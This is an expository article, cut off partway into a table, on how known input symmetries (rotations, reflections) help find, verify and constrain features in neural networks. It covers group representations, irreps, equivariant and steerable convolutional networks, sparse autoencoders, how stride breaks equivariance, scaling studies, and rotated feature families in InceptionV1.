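# Using known symmetries to find, verify and constrain features inside neural networks

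## Symmetry, equivariance and features: the ideas needed

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves unchanged whatever matters about it. A quarter-turn is a symmetry of a square. In a looser sense, it is also a symmetry of the question "what does this photograph show?", because a cup on its side is still a cup. Many inputs to neural networks have symmetries that people can write down before training, such as rotations of an image or a molecule, shifts of a signal, and reorderings of a set of points. These symmetries can help interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes internally. If a network treats rotated images consistently, we would expect its activations to change by some regular rule when the image turns, and a researcher can write that rule down and check it.

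A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in a single neuron or as a direction or subspace of its activations, though the term is used loosely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) is stricter and treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input, whether or not any network computes it. The stricter definition is useful for studying symmetry because it lets a researcher first ask how a property changes when the input is transformed, and then ask whether a given network encodes it that way.

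### Groups, actions and orbits

As an example, suppose four imaginary neurons all take input from the centre of an image. The first responds when the image gets brighter towards the right, the second towards the top, the third towards the left and the fourth towards the bottom. These are edge detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with activations $a = (a_0, a_{90}, a_{180}, a_{270})$. A patch that brightens strongly to the right and somewhat upwards might give $a = (8, 4, 0, 0)$.

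The four turns of the image about its centre, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise, form a group. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Geometric Deep Learning* by Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), defines a group as a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set, subject to three conditions. One element, the identity, does nothing. Every element has an inverse that undoes it. The placement of brackets makes no difference, so $(gh)k = g(hk)$. The four turns meet this definition. For example, two quarter-turns make a half-turn, and a turn by 270 degrees undoes a turn by 90. This group is called the cyclic group $C_4$. Adding the reflections of the square gives a dihedral group of 8 elements, in which order matters, because flipping and then turning can give a different result from turning and then flipping.

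A group action specifies how the elements of a group transform objects. It assigns to each group element $g$ and each object $x$ an object $gx$, such that the identity leaves every $x$ unchanged and acting with $h$ and then $g$ is the same as acting once with $gh$. The same group can act on many kinds of object. For example, a quarter-turn can rotate the pixels of an image or cyclically shift a list of four numbers by one place.

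The orbit of an input is the set of inputs that the group's transformations can produce from it. Under $C_4$, a typical photograph has an orbit of four images. A uniformly grey square has an orbit of one, and a picture that looks the same after a half turn but not a quarter turn has an orbit of two.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let $f$ be a network, or the part of it up to some layer. It is invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every group element $g$ and every input $x$. A classifier that gives a photograph the same label at all four orientations is invariant under $C_4$. Equivariance is the more general condition

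$$f(gx) = \rho(g)\,f(x),$$

where $\rho(g)$ is a fixed rule, the same for all inputs, for changing the output. A network that outlines the objects in an image should be equivariant, since the outlines ought to turn along with the image. Invariance is the special case in which $\rho(g)$ does nothing.

The four edge detectors are equivariant if they really are turned copies of one another. After a quarter-turn, the edge that brightened to the right brightens upwards, so the 90-degree detector now responds as strongly as the 0-degree detector did before. Every activation moves one place along, the last one wraps round to the front, and $(8, 4, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0, 8, 4, 0)$. As a matrix, the rule is

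$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(\text{turned image}) = P\,f(\text{image}).$$

$P$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, so it reorders the numbers without altering them. None of the four neurons is invariant to the turn, but the way they change as a set is predictable.

### Group representations and irreps

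Two quarter-turns of the image correspond to $P^2$ and three to $P^3$. Four turns restore the original image, so $P^4$ is the identity matrix. Combining turns corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A rule $\rho$ that assigns a matrix to each group element so that $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$ is called a group representation. Equivariance would mean much less without this requirement, because a researcher who could pick a new matrix for every image would find "equivariance" in any network. Instead, a single $P$ has to work for all images, and its fourth power has to be the identity.

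A change of coordinates separates the four activations into quantities that behave differently under rotation. The average, $(a_0 + a_{90} + a_{180} + a_{270})/4$, is invariant because shuffling four numbers does not change their average. It measures how much edge there is, regardless of the edge's direction. The alternating pattern, $(a_0 - a_{90} + a_{180} - a_{270})/4$, compares left-right edges with up-down ones, and each quarter-turn flips its sign. The remaining pair, $(a_0 - a_{180},\; a_{90} - a_{270})$, gives the coordinates of an arrow in the plane that points towards the brighter side and makes a quarter-turn whenever the image does.

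| Quantity | Before the turn | After the turn | Effect of a quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four activations | (8, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 4, 0) | each moves one place along |
| Average | 3 | 3 | none |
| Alternating pattern | 1 | −1 | sign flips |
| Rotating pair | (8, 4) | (−4, 8) | arrow turns by 90 degrees |

These quantities hold the same information as the original four numbers, and one can recover the activations from them. Stack the new coordinates in the order average, pair, alternating pattern, and the matrix $P$ turns into

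$$Q^{-1} P\, Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&-1&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&-1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $Q$ is the matrix that converts the new coordinates back into the old ones. The blocks on the diagonal (a 1, a 2×2 rotation and a −1) never mix. Each of them is an irreducible group representation, or irrep. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) gives the exact condition: no smaller subspace, apart from zero, stays within itself under every element of the group. The rotating pair meets it because a 90-degree rotation of the plane moves every line through the origin onto a different line. (With complex numbers the pair does split, into two pieces that a quarter-turn multiplies by $i$ and $-i$. Papers differ on which convention they use, which changes the count of irreps and nothing else.)

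Every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreps in this way. In the programming tutorial *GDL*, Cesa does the same calculation for $C_8$, splitting a list of eight activations into blocks of size 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1. For cyclic groups, the irreps are the frequencies of Fourier analysis. The average has frequency zero, the rotating pair has frequency one because it turns once each time the image does, and the alternating pattern has the highest frequency that four samples can carry. Groups in which the order of operations matters always have at least one irrep that needs matrices larger than 1×1, even with complex numbers.

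The usual nonlinearity, ReLU, affects which coordinates a network uses. It replaces negative numbers with zero, one neuron at a time. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* explains that any operation that treats each neuron separately and identically commutes with a permutation, because shuffling the numbers before or after the operation gives the same result. Such an operation does not in general commute with a rotation. Applying ReLU to the pair $(8, 4)$ and then rotating it 90° counterclockwise gives $(-4, 8)$, while rotating first and then applying ReLU gives $(0, 8)$. So a layer of ReLU neurons can hold four rotated copies of a detector and stay exactly equivariant, but using two ReLU neurons to hold the arrow directly would break equivariance.

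### Features that are not single neurons

The example assumed that each detector has its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised a weaker assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, on which features correspond to directions in the space of activations. The activations on an input $x$ are then a weighted sum $\sum_i z_i(x)\,v_i$, where $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. ("Representation" here means encoding, not a group representation.) Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all features work like this, from a weak version, that some do, and note that the weak one is very hard to refute. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's originators, clarifies that the essential properties are that features combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling,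 and that a feature with both properties may occupy more than one dimension. The rotating pair would qualify, with the arrow's angle giving the direction of the edge and its length giving the strength.

If features are directions, a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The directions can then no longer all be at right angles, so reading off one feature picks up some interference from the others. This does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active on any input, a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for a linear readout to recover each feature to within a fixed error, and that no scheme can use many fewer. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Superposition makes networks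 harder to interpret because single neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a network stored the four edge detectors in superposition, a quarter-turn of the image would still permute four directions, but nobody would see it by looking at neurons one at a time.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for recovering those directions. It is a small second network that takes the activations $a$ of the first, encodes them as a longer list $c$ of mostly zero coefficients, and rebuilds them from a learned dictionary:

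$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,c + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1 .$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, penalises the use of many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this form. An earlier version, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), used one matrix for both encoding and decoding. It also fixed the length of each direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients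 smaller. The loss has no term for symmetry. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) points out that an ordinary SAE may therefore need a separate direction for the same feature at each orientation, with no record that those directions belong together.

### Whose symmetry it is

"This problem has rotational symmetry" can be a claim about the data, the task or the network, and one of these claims can easily be true without the others. The data are symmetric if transformed inputs turn up as often as the originals. This is roughly true of satellite images under rotation, but not of holiday photographs, because people hold cameras upright. The task is symmetric if transforming the input leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it by a known rule. Naming the animal in a photograph is a rotation-invariant task even though the photographs are nearly all upright, but reading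 digits is not, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. The network is symmetric if it satisfies $f(gx) = \rho(g)f(x)$. A network can fail to satisfy this equation when the task is symmetric, or satisfy it when the task is not, as with a fully rotation-invariant digit reader, which cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

Networks also have a symmetry unrelated to their inputs. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This holds for every ordinary network, so we can't use it to find out what a network has learned. The permutation $P$, by contrast, describes how activations move between neurons when the image turns, while the weights stay fixed.

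Most symmetries of a task are of no use to an analyst. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives the example of a transformation that swaps two inputs with the same label and leaves every other input alone. It preserves all the labels, but finding it requires already knowing them. The useful symmetries are those known from geometry, physics or the definition of the problem.

A network's equivariance can be built in or learned. If it is built in, the architecture guarantees that the equation holds for any weights, including random ones before training. This requires every layer to preserve equivariance, because a single layer that doesn't can break it for the whole network. Learned equivariance arises during training without anything enforcing it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call the two kinds "designed" and "natural",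 and warn that the natural kind may be inexact, with one neuron in a set wired slightly differently or a copy missing. Researchers therefore have to establish learned equivariance empirically, for a particular network on particular inputs.

### Finding, verifying and constraining

A known symmetry can help an analyst find features. If the analyst has identified edge detectors at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the group predicts a fourth at 270, and the analyst knows in advance what it should respond to. Such sets of transformed copies are feature families; the curve detectors of image networks are a well-known example. If the search fails, the family may have a real gap, which Olah and colleagues call a "hole", or the network may represent the missing detector as a direction spread over many neurons, and the symmetry cannot determine which is the case.

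Equivariance can also help verify a proposed feature. An analyst records the activations on an image, rotates the image, records them again, and compares the result with the prediction from $P$. Any measure of the gap between $f(gx)$ and $\rho(g)f(x)$ is an equivariance error. The test takes little compute and needs no labels. It can also refute the proposal, unlike looking at pictures that excite a neuron and deciding what they have in common. But it checks only how the features transform. Four corner detectors would pass the same test as four edge detectors, and so would four dead neurons that always output zero. An analyst still needs other evidence about what the neurons detect.

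Finally, symmetry reduces the number of weights that can vary independently. Let a weight matrix $W$ connect the four edge detectors to four detectors in the next layer that permute in the same way. In general $W$ has 16 free entries. If it respects the quarter-turn, then $WP = PW$, which forces each row to be a shifted copy of the row above and leaves 4 free entries. In terms of the irreps, these 4 degrees of freedom are one number that scales the average, one that scales the alternating pattern, and two that together scale and rotate the arrow. No weights connect one of these quantities to another. An analyst who understands one row therefore understands all of them, apart from any exceptions training has left. A designer can rule out such exceptions by imposing the equation before training starts, which is called weight tying.

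## Group-convolutional and steerable networks: symmetry built into the architecture

An ordinary convolutional network already has one symmetry built in, the shift. Each layer slides a small filter across the image and records how strongly it matches at each position. The filter's weights are the same everywhere, so if the image moves three pixels to the right, the map of matches moves with it. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended this weight sharing to quarter-turns and reflections, and much of the later work on equivariant image networks builds on their construction.

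### From sliding a filter to turning it

Write $f(y)$ for the brightness of the image at pixel $y$, and $\psi$ for the filter. An ordinary convolution computes, at each position $x$,

$$(f \star \psi)(x) = \sum_{y} f(y)\,\psi(y - x).$$

Rotating an image by a quarter turn does not simply rotate the output map of a filter that matches edges brightening to the right, because the filter no longer matches those edges once they brighten upwards. As Cohen and Welling show, convolving a rotated image with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way, and then rotating the output. So if an ordinary network happens to learn all four rotated copies of a filter, the stack of their output maps is equivariant, although no single map is. A group convolution supplies these copies by construction.

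The first layer lifts the image to a function on the group. It moves the filter by every element $g$ of the group, which here means every combination of a shift and a quarter-turn:

$$(f \star \psi)(g) = \sum_{y} f(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y).$$

The output consists of four maps, one for each orientation of the filter, with one number at each pixel. If $\psi$ is the 0-degree edge detector from the previous section, the four numbers at a pixel are the activations $(a_0, a_{90}, a_{180}, a_{270})$. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates each map by the same amount and moves it into the next orientation's slot.

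Later layers receive functions on the group, so their filters have to be functions on the group as well, and the sum runs over group elements instead of pixels:

$$(f \star \psi)(g) = \sum_{h} f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h).$$

Such a filter has four planes of weights, one for each orientation of the incoming feature. For example, a filter for the lower-left corner of a bright square has positive weights for a 0-degree edge just above the centre (the square's left side) and a 90-degree edge just to the right of the centre (its bottom side). Turning this filter 90 degrees counter-clockwise requires both turning the planes and relabelling them. The turned filter responds to a 90-degree edge on the left and a 180-degree edge above, the two sides that meet at the lower-right corner. Each weight depends only on $g^{-1}h$, the pose of the input feature relative to the detector, so all four corner detectors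 share one set of weights.

The proof of equivariance takes one line. Transforming the input by a group element $u$ replaces $f(h)$ with $f(u^{-1}h)$, and then

$$\sum_h f(u^{-1}h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h) = \sum_h f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}uh) = \sum_h f(h)\,\psi\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}h\big) = (f \star \psi)(u^{-1}g).$$

The first step replaces $h$ with $uh$, which is valid because multiplying every group element by $u$ only reorders them. The result is the original output with its entries moved by $u$.

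ReLU preserves this equivariance because it applies the same function to every entry. Biases and normalisation constants preserve it too, provided the four orientations share them. To get an invariant label, the network takes the maximum or average over orientations at the end. It should not do so earlier, because later layers would then receive the edges' positions without their orientations and could not tell whether two edges form a corner. The extra computation comes almost entirely from running an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set of filters, since rotating a small filter takes very little.

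### The constraint on a weight matrix

Group convolution solves a special case of a more general problem. Suppose a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ receives activations $x$ that transform by the group representation $\rho_{\text{in}}$, and its outputs should transform by $\rho_{\text{out}}$. Transforming first and then applying the layer gives $W\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x$. Applying the layer first gives $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)Wx$. The two have to agree for every $x$, so the matrices must be equal:

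$$W\rho_{\text{in}}(g) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,W \quad \text{for every } g.$$

This condition is linear in $W$, so sums and multiples of solutions are solutions. A designer can therefore compute a basis of solutions before training and train only the coefficients. If the equation holds for $g$ and for $h$, it also holds for $gh$, so for $C_4$ it is enough to check the quarter-turn.

For four edge detectors feeding four detectors in the next layer, this is the condition $WP = PW$ from the previous section. Number the detectors 0 to 3, counting modulo 4, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to output $i$. Then $(WP)_{ij} = W_{i,\,j+1}$ and $(PW)_{ij} = W_{i-1,\,j}$. Setting these equal shows that a step down and a step to the right together never change the weight. $W_{ij}$ therefore depends only on $i - j$, and the matrix is circulant:

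$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_0 & w_3 & w_2 & w_1\\ w_1 & w_0 & w_3 & w_2\\ w_2 & w_1 & w_0 & w_3\\ w_3 & w_2 & w_1 & w_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This explains the 4 free weights stated earlier. The layer is also a group convolution over $C_4$, because each weight depends only on the rotation between the input and output detectors.

Schur's lemma gives the same count from the irreps. The lemma is that if a linear map between two irreps commutes with the group, it is either zero or invertible. This is because the vectors the map sends to zero and the vectors it can produce each form a subspace that the group maps to itself, and an irrep has no such subspaces except zero and the whole space. If the two irreps are the same and the numbers are complex, the map $M$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda$. Then $M - \lambda I$ also commutes with the group but is not invertible, so it must be zero, and $M = \lambda I$.

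The four detectors contain three different irreps (the average, the alternating pattern and the rotating pair) once each, so no weight can connect one to another. The first two get one number each. For the pair, which is irreducible only over the real numbers, $M$ has to commute with a 90-degree rotation, and writing out the four entries leaves two free. The total is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. In the coordinates of the previous section, with the irreps ordered as average, pair, alternating pattern,

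$$Q^{-1}WQ = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha&0&0&0\\ 0&\beta&-\gamma&0\\ 0&\gamma&\beta&0\\ 0&0&0&\delta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{aligned} \alpha &= w_0+w_1+w_2+w_3, & \beta &= w_0-w_2,\\ \delta &= w_0-w_1+w_2-w_3, & \gamma &= w_1-w_3. \end{aligned}$$

An analyst can read a layer's effect from these four numbers. Suppose each output detector adds the input at its own orientation and subtracts the input at the opposite orientation, so that $w = (1, 0, -1, 0)$. Then $\alpha = \delta = \gamma = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, so the layer removes the average and the alternating pattern and doubles the length of the arrow.

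In an image, a filter also covers neighbouring pixels, and each position $x$ within the filter has its own weight matrix $k(x)$. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, use the corresponding constraint

$$k(gx) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,k(x)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g^{-1}).$$

At the centre of the filter, $gx = x$, so the equation reduces to the earlier one. Elsewhere, the matrix at one position determines the matrices at the positions it rotates to. A 3×3 filter between two sets of four detectors therefore has 36 free weights instead of 144: 4 at the centre, 16 at one side pixel and 16 at one corner pixel. These determine the weights at the other six positions.

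### Steerable features and their nonlinearities

The constraint works for any choice of $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$, so a designer is not limited to channels that are rotated copies of one another. *Steerable CNNs* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) lets the designer declare a type for each set of channels, meaning the group representation by which those channels transform. These features are steerable, which means that one can compute their activations on a rotated image from those on the original without running the network again. For the linear layers, a type is a short list of integers giving the number of copies of each irrep in the channels.

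The number of weights follows from these lists. An irrep that appears $m_i$ times in the input and $m_i'$ times in the output contributes $m_i m_i'$ weights. (This holds for complex irreps and for real irreps that do not split further over the complex numbers.) Cohen and Welling work with the dihedral group of 8 elements, which has four one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep. A 3×3 patch of a grey image contains them 3, 0, 1, 1 and 2 times, and a family of eight turned and reflected detectors contains them 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 times. Connecting the two takes $3 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 9$ weights instead of 72, because the designer chooses only one 3×3 filter and the other seven are turned or reflected copies of it.

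The zero in that list is for the irrep that is unchanged by rotations but changes sign under reflections, so no linear 3×3 filter on a grey image can produce a feature of this type.

For linear layers, the choice of coordinates makes no difference. Rewriting four edge detectors as an average, an arrow and an alternating pattern changes neither the set of possible functions nor the number of weights. The nonlinearity is what makes coordinates matter. It has to commute with the group too, and Cohen and Welling and Weiler and Cesa work out which nonlinearities suit which types:

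| How the group acts on the channels | Example | Nonlinearities that keep equivariance |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders them | four edge detectors | any function applied to each channel alike, such as ReLU |
| Reorders them and flips some signs | the alternating pattern, or the arrow under quarter-turns | ReLU applied to each number and to its negative, keeping both results |
| Rotates them by other angles | an arrow under eighth-turns | functions of the arrow's length, or scaling by a separate invariant channel |

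The running example illustrates the middle row. Applying ReLU to the arrow $(8, 4)$ and to its negative gives four values, $(8, 4, 0, 0)$. After a quarter-turn the arrow is $(-4, 8)$ and the values are $(0, 8, 4, 0)$. The operation has turned the arrow back into four detectors, which the quarter-turn permutes.

In three dimensions the choice is harder, because a designer cannot sample rotations as finely as desired and still have a group. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), explains that the only finite groups of 3D rotations are those of the Platonic solids, apart from rotations about a single axis and the rotations that map a flat polygon to itself. Networks for molecules therefore often use irreps directly. Their linear layers can mix different 3D vectors but must apply the same weight to all three components of each vector, which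 again follows from Schur's lemma.

### What an analyst knows before looking at any weight

The architecture of a group-convolutional or steerable network fixes how every channel transforms under the symmetry. An analyst can therefore read the feature families in each layer from the specification, whereas finding them in an ordinary network takes work. The specification also determines which weights are copies of each other and which connections must be zero. If a layer has 80 channels in families of eight, the analyst has ten filters to study.

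However, the equivariance test from the previous section is much less useful for these networks, because they pass it even with random weights. Passing confirms that the code is correct but gives no evidence about what they learned.

The pattern each family detects is also unknown, because the nine free numbers in a 3×3 filter could form an edge detector, a corner detector or nothing recognisable.

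A less obvious gap appears when irreps repeat. Suppose a layer has ten families of four detectors at each pixel, 40 channels in all. They contain ten averages, ten alternating patterns and ten arrows. Every mixture of the averages is invariant, so symmetry alone does not determine whether the meaningful quantity is the average of family A or the sum of the averages of A and B. By the counting rule above, the linear maps that mix the 40 channels and commute with the group form a space of dimension $100 + 100 + 200 = 400$, compared with 1,600 for all linear maps. Symmetry therefore removes three quarters of the freedom to choose coordinates. ReLU does single out individual channels, but if the network stores features in superposition, those channels need not be the right units either. The remaining freedom can cause misreadings of equivariant latent spaces, which a later section discusses.

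### Early benchmark results

In one of the first tests, on a dataset of randomly rotated handwritten digits, Cohen and Welling replaced the layers of a seven-layer network with quarter-turn convolutions, kept the number of parameters about the same, and cut the error from 5.03% to 2.28%. The previous best was 3.98%. A version that took the maximum over orientations after every layer had an error of 3.21%, which supports the argument against early invariance.

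On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, making a 44-layer network equivariant to rotations and reflections lowered the error from 9.45% to 6.46%, or from 5.61% to 4.94% when training also used shifted and mirrored copies. The objects in these photographs are mostly upright, so the gain cannot come from a rotational symmetry of the whole dataset. Weiler and Cesa plausibly attribute it to small patterns such as edges, which occur at all orientations even when whole scenes do not. They therefore allow a network to be equivariant to a larger group in its early layers than in its later ones.

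The steerable networks later reached 3.65% error on the same data with 9.1 million parameters, against 4.17% for an ordinary wide network with 36.5 million. With only 2,000 training images, error depended on the mixture of types. Networks made of a single type mostly had 30–40% error, compared with about 30% for an ordinary network. Full families of eight reached 26.75%, and a mixture of permuting types and irreps reached 24.48%.

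### How pixel grids break the guarantee

The proofs above treat the image as an infinite grid that the group maps onto itself. A square grid allows this only for quarter-turns and reflections, so a network built for eighth-turns is only approximately equivariant, as Weiler and Cesa note. Their filters for finer rotations are smooth waves around a circle. Near the centre of a filter, there are too few pixels to distinguish a fast wave from a slower one. They limit this aliasing by discarding the fast waves, but nonlinearities can reintroduce it. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that pointwise nonlinearities contribute substantially to violations of equivariance, even in networks designed for it.

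Stride can break equivariance even to quarter-turns. Most image networks shrink their maps by evaluating the filter at every second pixel, a stride of 2. In the original theory, this loses equivariance to shifts by an odd number of pixels but should keep equivariance to quarter-turns. Whether it does depends on the image's width. For example, a window two pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time across a row of five covers pixels 1–2 and 3–4 but misses pixel 5. If the row is reversed, the window misses the original pixel 1 instead. The layer then reads different data, so reordering its outputs cannot restore equivariance.

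Romero, Bekkers and colleagues (2020), in *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, had noticed that this made their own CIFAR-10 networks only approximately equivariant. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derived the exact condition. For an input $i$ pixels wide, a window of width $k$ and a stride of $s$, every layer must satisfy

$$(i - k) \bmod s = 0.$$

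They then trained a small network, with a group convolution and a maximum over orientations, to distinguish an image from the same image rotated by 90 degrees. A rotation-invariant network cannot do this. With a window of 3 and a stride of 2, the network separated the two perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide and failed when it was 33 pixels wide.

Networks can also learn to use the loophole without being specifically trained to do so. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a quarter-turn network on ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled photographs, at the usual width of 224 pixels. They measured equivariance error by comparing the feature maps of a turned image with the correctly transformed feature maps of the original, taking the square root of the summed squared differences and dividing by the number of entries. In the last stage of the network, this error fell early in training,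 then rose and settled above its value at random initialisation. They report that a network also learned to break its equivariance on tissue images, which have no natural upright orientation.

To see how this affects accuracy, they compared approximate networks with exact ones, changing only the input size. The table gives percentage accuracy on the normal test images and the average over all four quarter-turns of the same images.

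| Dataset and test images | Ordinary | Approximately equivariant | Exactly equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, upright | 70.00 | 72.48 | 72.55 |
| ImageNet, four turns | 48.10 | 60.01 | 72.55 |
| CIFAR-10, upright | 93.20 | 94.80 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-10, four turns | 52.68 | 79.19 | 93.41 |

The two equivariant networks look the same on upright ImageNet photographs, so the ordinary benchmark can't be used to tell that one of them is only approximately equivariant. An analyst who assumed that both obey the transformation rule would be badly wrong about that one, but can check for the problem with simple arithmetic on the layer sizes. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021) offers a different remedy, in which the feature map determines where the sampling grid starts, so that the grid moves with the input.

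The effect of padding, the border of zeros that designers add around an image, is less well understood. A border of equal width on all sides maps onto itself under a quarter-turn, and with a stride of 2 it doesn't affect the condition above, since it adds an even number of pixels to the width. An unequal border would break quarter-turn equivariance directly. But even an equal border marks where the image ends, so a filter's output can depend on its absolute position, which breaks equivariance to shifts. Edixhoven and colleagues found that padding had a large influence on how well their networks handled unseen rotations, but could not explain why.

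### Is the symmetry worth building in?

Many researchers think equivariant layers are not worth their drawbacks. Lippmann and Hamprecht list the common objections, which are that these layers are slower, fit poorly with hardware built for large matrix multiplications, and need careful tuning. In a 3D network that uses irreps up to degree $L$, the standard operation for combining features takes on the order of $L^6$ operations if done naively, although a later method reduces this to $L^3$. The equivariance constraint also removes flexibility that can be useful, as the upright CIFAR-10 row above suggests.

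The alternative is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network learns the symmetry by training on randomly transformed copies of the data. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biomolecules, uses this approach, and its developers reported that they did not need built-in rotational symmetry. Some atomistic models, which predict energies and forces, also omit it. This approach reflects what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods given enough computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in.

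Schur's lemma partly addresses the complaint that these networks need too much computation. Suppose half of a layer's channels are unchanged by a left-right mirror and the other half change sign. No weights can connect the two halves, so half the weight matrix is zero and can be skipped. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) applies this to three modern families of image classifiers on ImageNet and roughly halves both their parameters and their arithmetic. The remaining blocks are ordinary dense matrices, which run efficiently on existing hardware.

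Whether ordinary networks catch up with enough computation is an empirical matter. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested it on simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The networks saw two moments and had to predict the next. One was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer equivariant to 3D shifts, rotations and reflections. Training budgets ran from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a budget $C$, the best achievable losses fitted

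$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary network's throughout. This is a substantial advantage, because at the fitted rate the ordinary network would need roughly 13 times the computation to halve its loss. The estimate that the two curves would meet near $10^{27}$ FLOPs is unreliable, because the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap and it requires extrapolating eight orders of magnitude from this experiment.

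Augmentation did close the gap in data efficiency when training data were scarce and the networks saw each example thousands of times. The bigger caveat is that Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in theoretical operations. Two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. In practice, that could cancel most of the equivariant transformer's advantage over the ordinary one.

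In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces on up to 34 million molecular structures, and got a stronger result. Loss fell as a power of computation, measured in FLOPs, with an exponent of 0.14 for a network without rotational constraints, 0.17 for one using vectors, 0.26 for one using distances and angles, and 0.40 for one using higher irreps. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the unconstrained network's loss by about 28% and the higher-irrep network's by about 60%, so the gap widens with scale. The ordering was similar when computation was measured in GPU-hours.

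Penalizing the unconstrained network for wrong answers on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, to teach it the symmetry, left the exponent at 0.14 and increased training compute sixfold. Augmentation over 100 passes through a small subset prevented overfitting but also did not improve the exponent.

I would not put all of the difference between 0.14 and 0.40 down to symmetry.

The four networks differ in other ways, including how many atoms take part in each message. The one using distances and angles scaled better than the one using vectors, even though its internal features have a simpler rotational type. In a cleaner comparison within a single architecture, raising the highest irrep degree from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers, which were unstable in their tests and are the strongest candidates for learning a symmetry from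 data.

In both scaling studies, equivariance helped at every budget tried, but the results differ on whether the advantage grows, and the tasks and architectures are too different to settle the question. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the wider evidence as conflicting. They also report that, contrary to the usual intuition, networks with exact equivariance improved faster as data grew in some molecular experiments, while augmentation gave better accuracy when data were scarce. They advise against any general rule for or against building the symmetry in, and call for more side-by-side comparisons.

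## Rotated and mirrored feature families in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional image classifier from 2014. Convolution builds in shift symmetry, but nothing in the architecture ties a filter to rotated or mirrored copies of itself. Training on ImageNet produced such copies anyway. Olah and colleagues catalogued them in 2020, and their catalogue is still a reference point for later work on learned feature families.

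*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers found the families by examining neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they made a feature visualisation, an image optimised to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. They also collected the photographs that activated the neuron most and studied the weights into and out of it. They grouped neurons that differed only by a small change, such as a rotation, into the same family.

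The shift symmetry built into InceptionV1 reduced the number of neurons to study. Each "neuron" here is one filter shared across positions in the image, so the researchers had one curve detector to study at each angle, whereas a neuroscientist studying an animal's visual system faces tens of thousands of shifted copies.

### The families

| Transformation | Example | Where the copies are |
|---|---|---|
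| Rotation, repeating after 360° | curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors | early layers |
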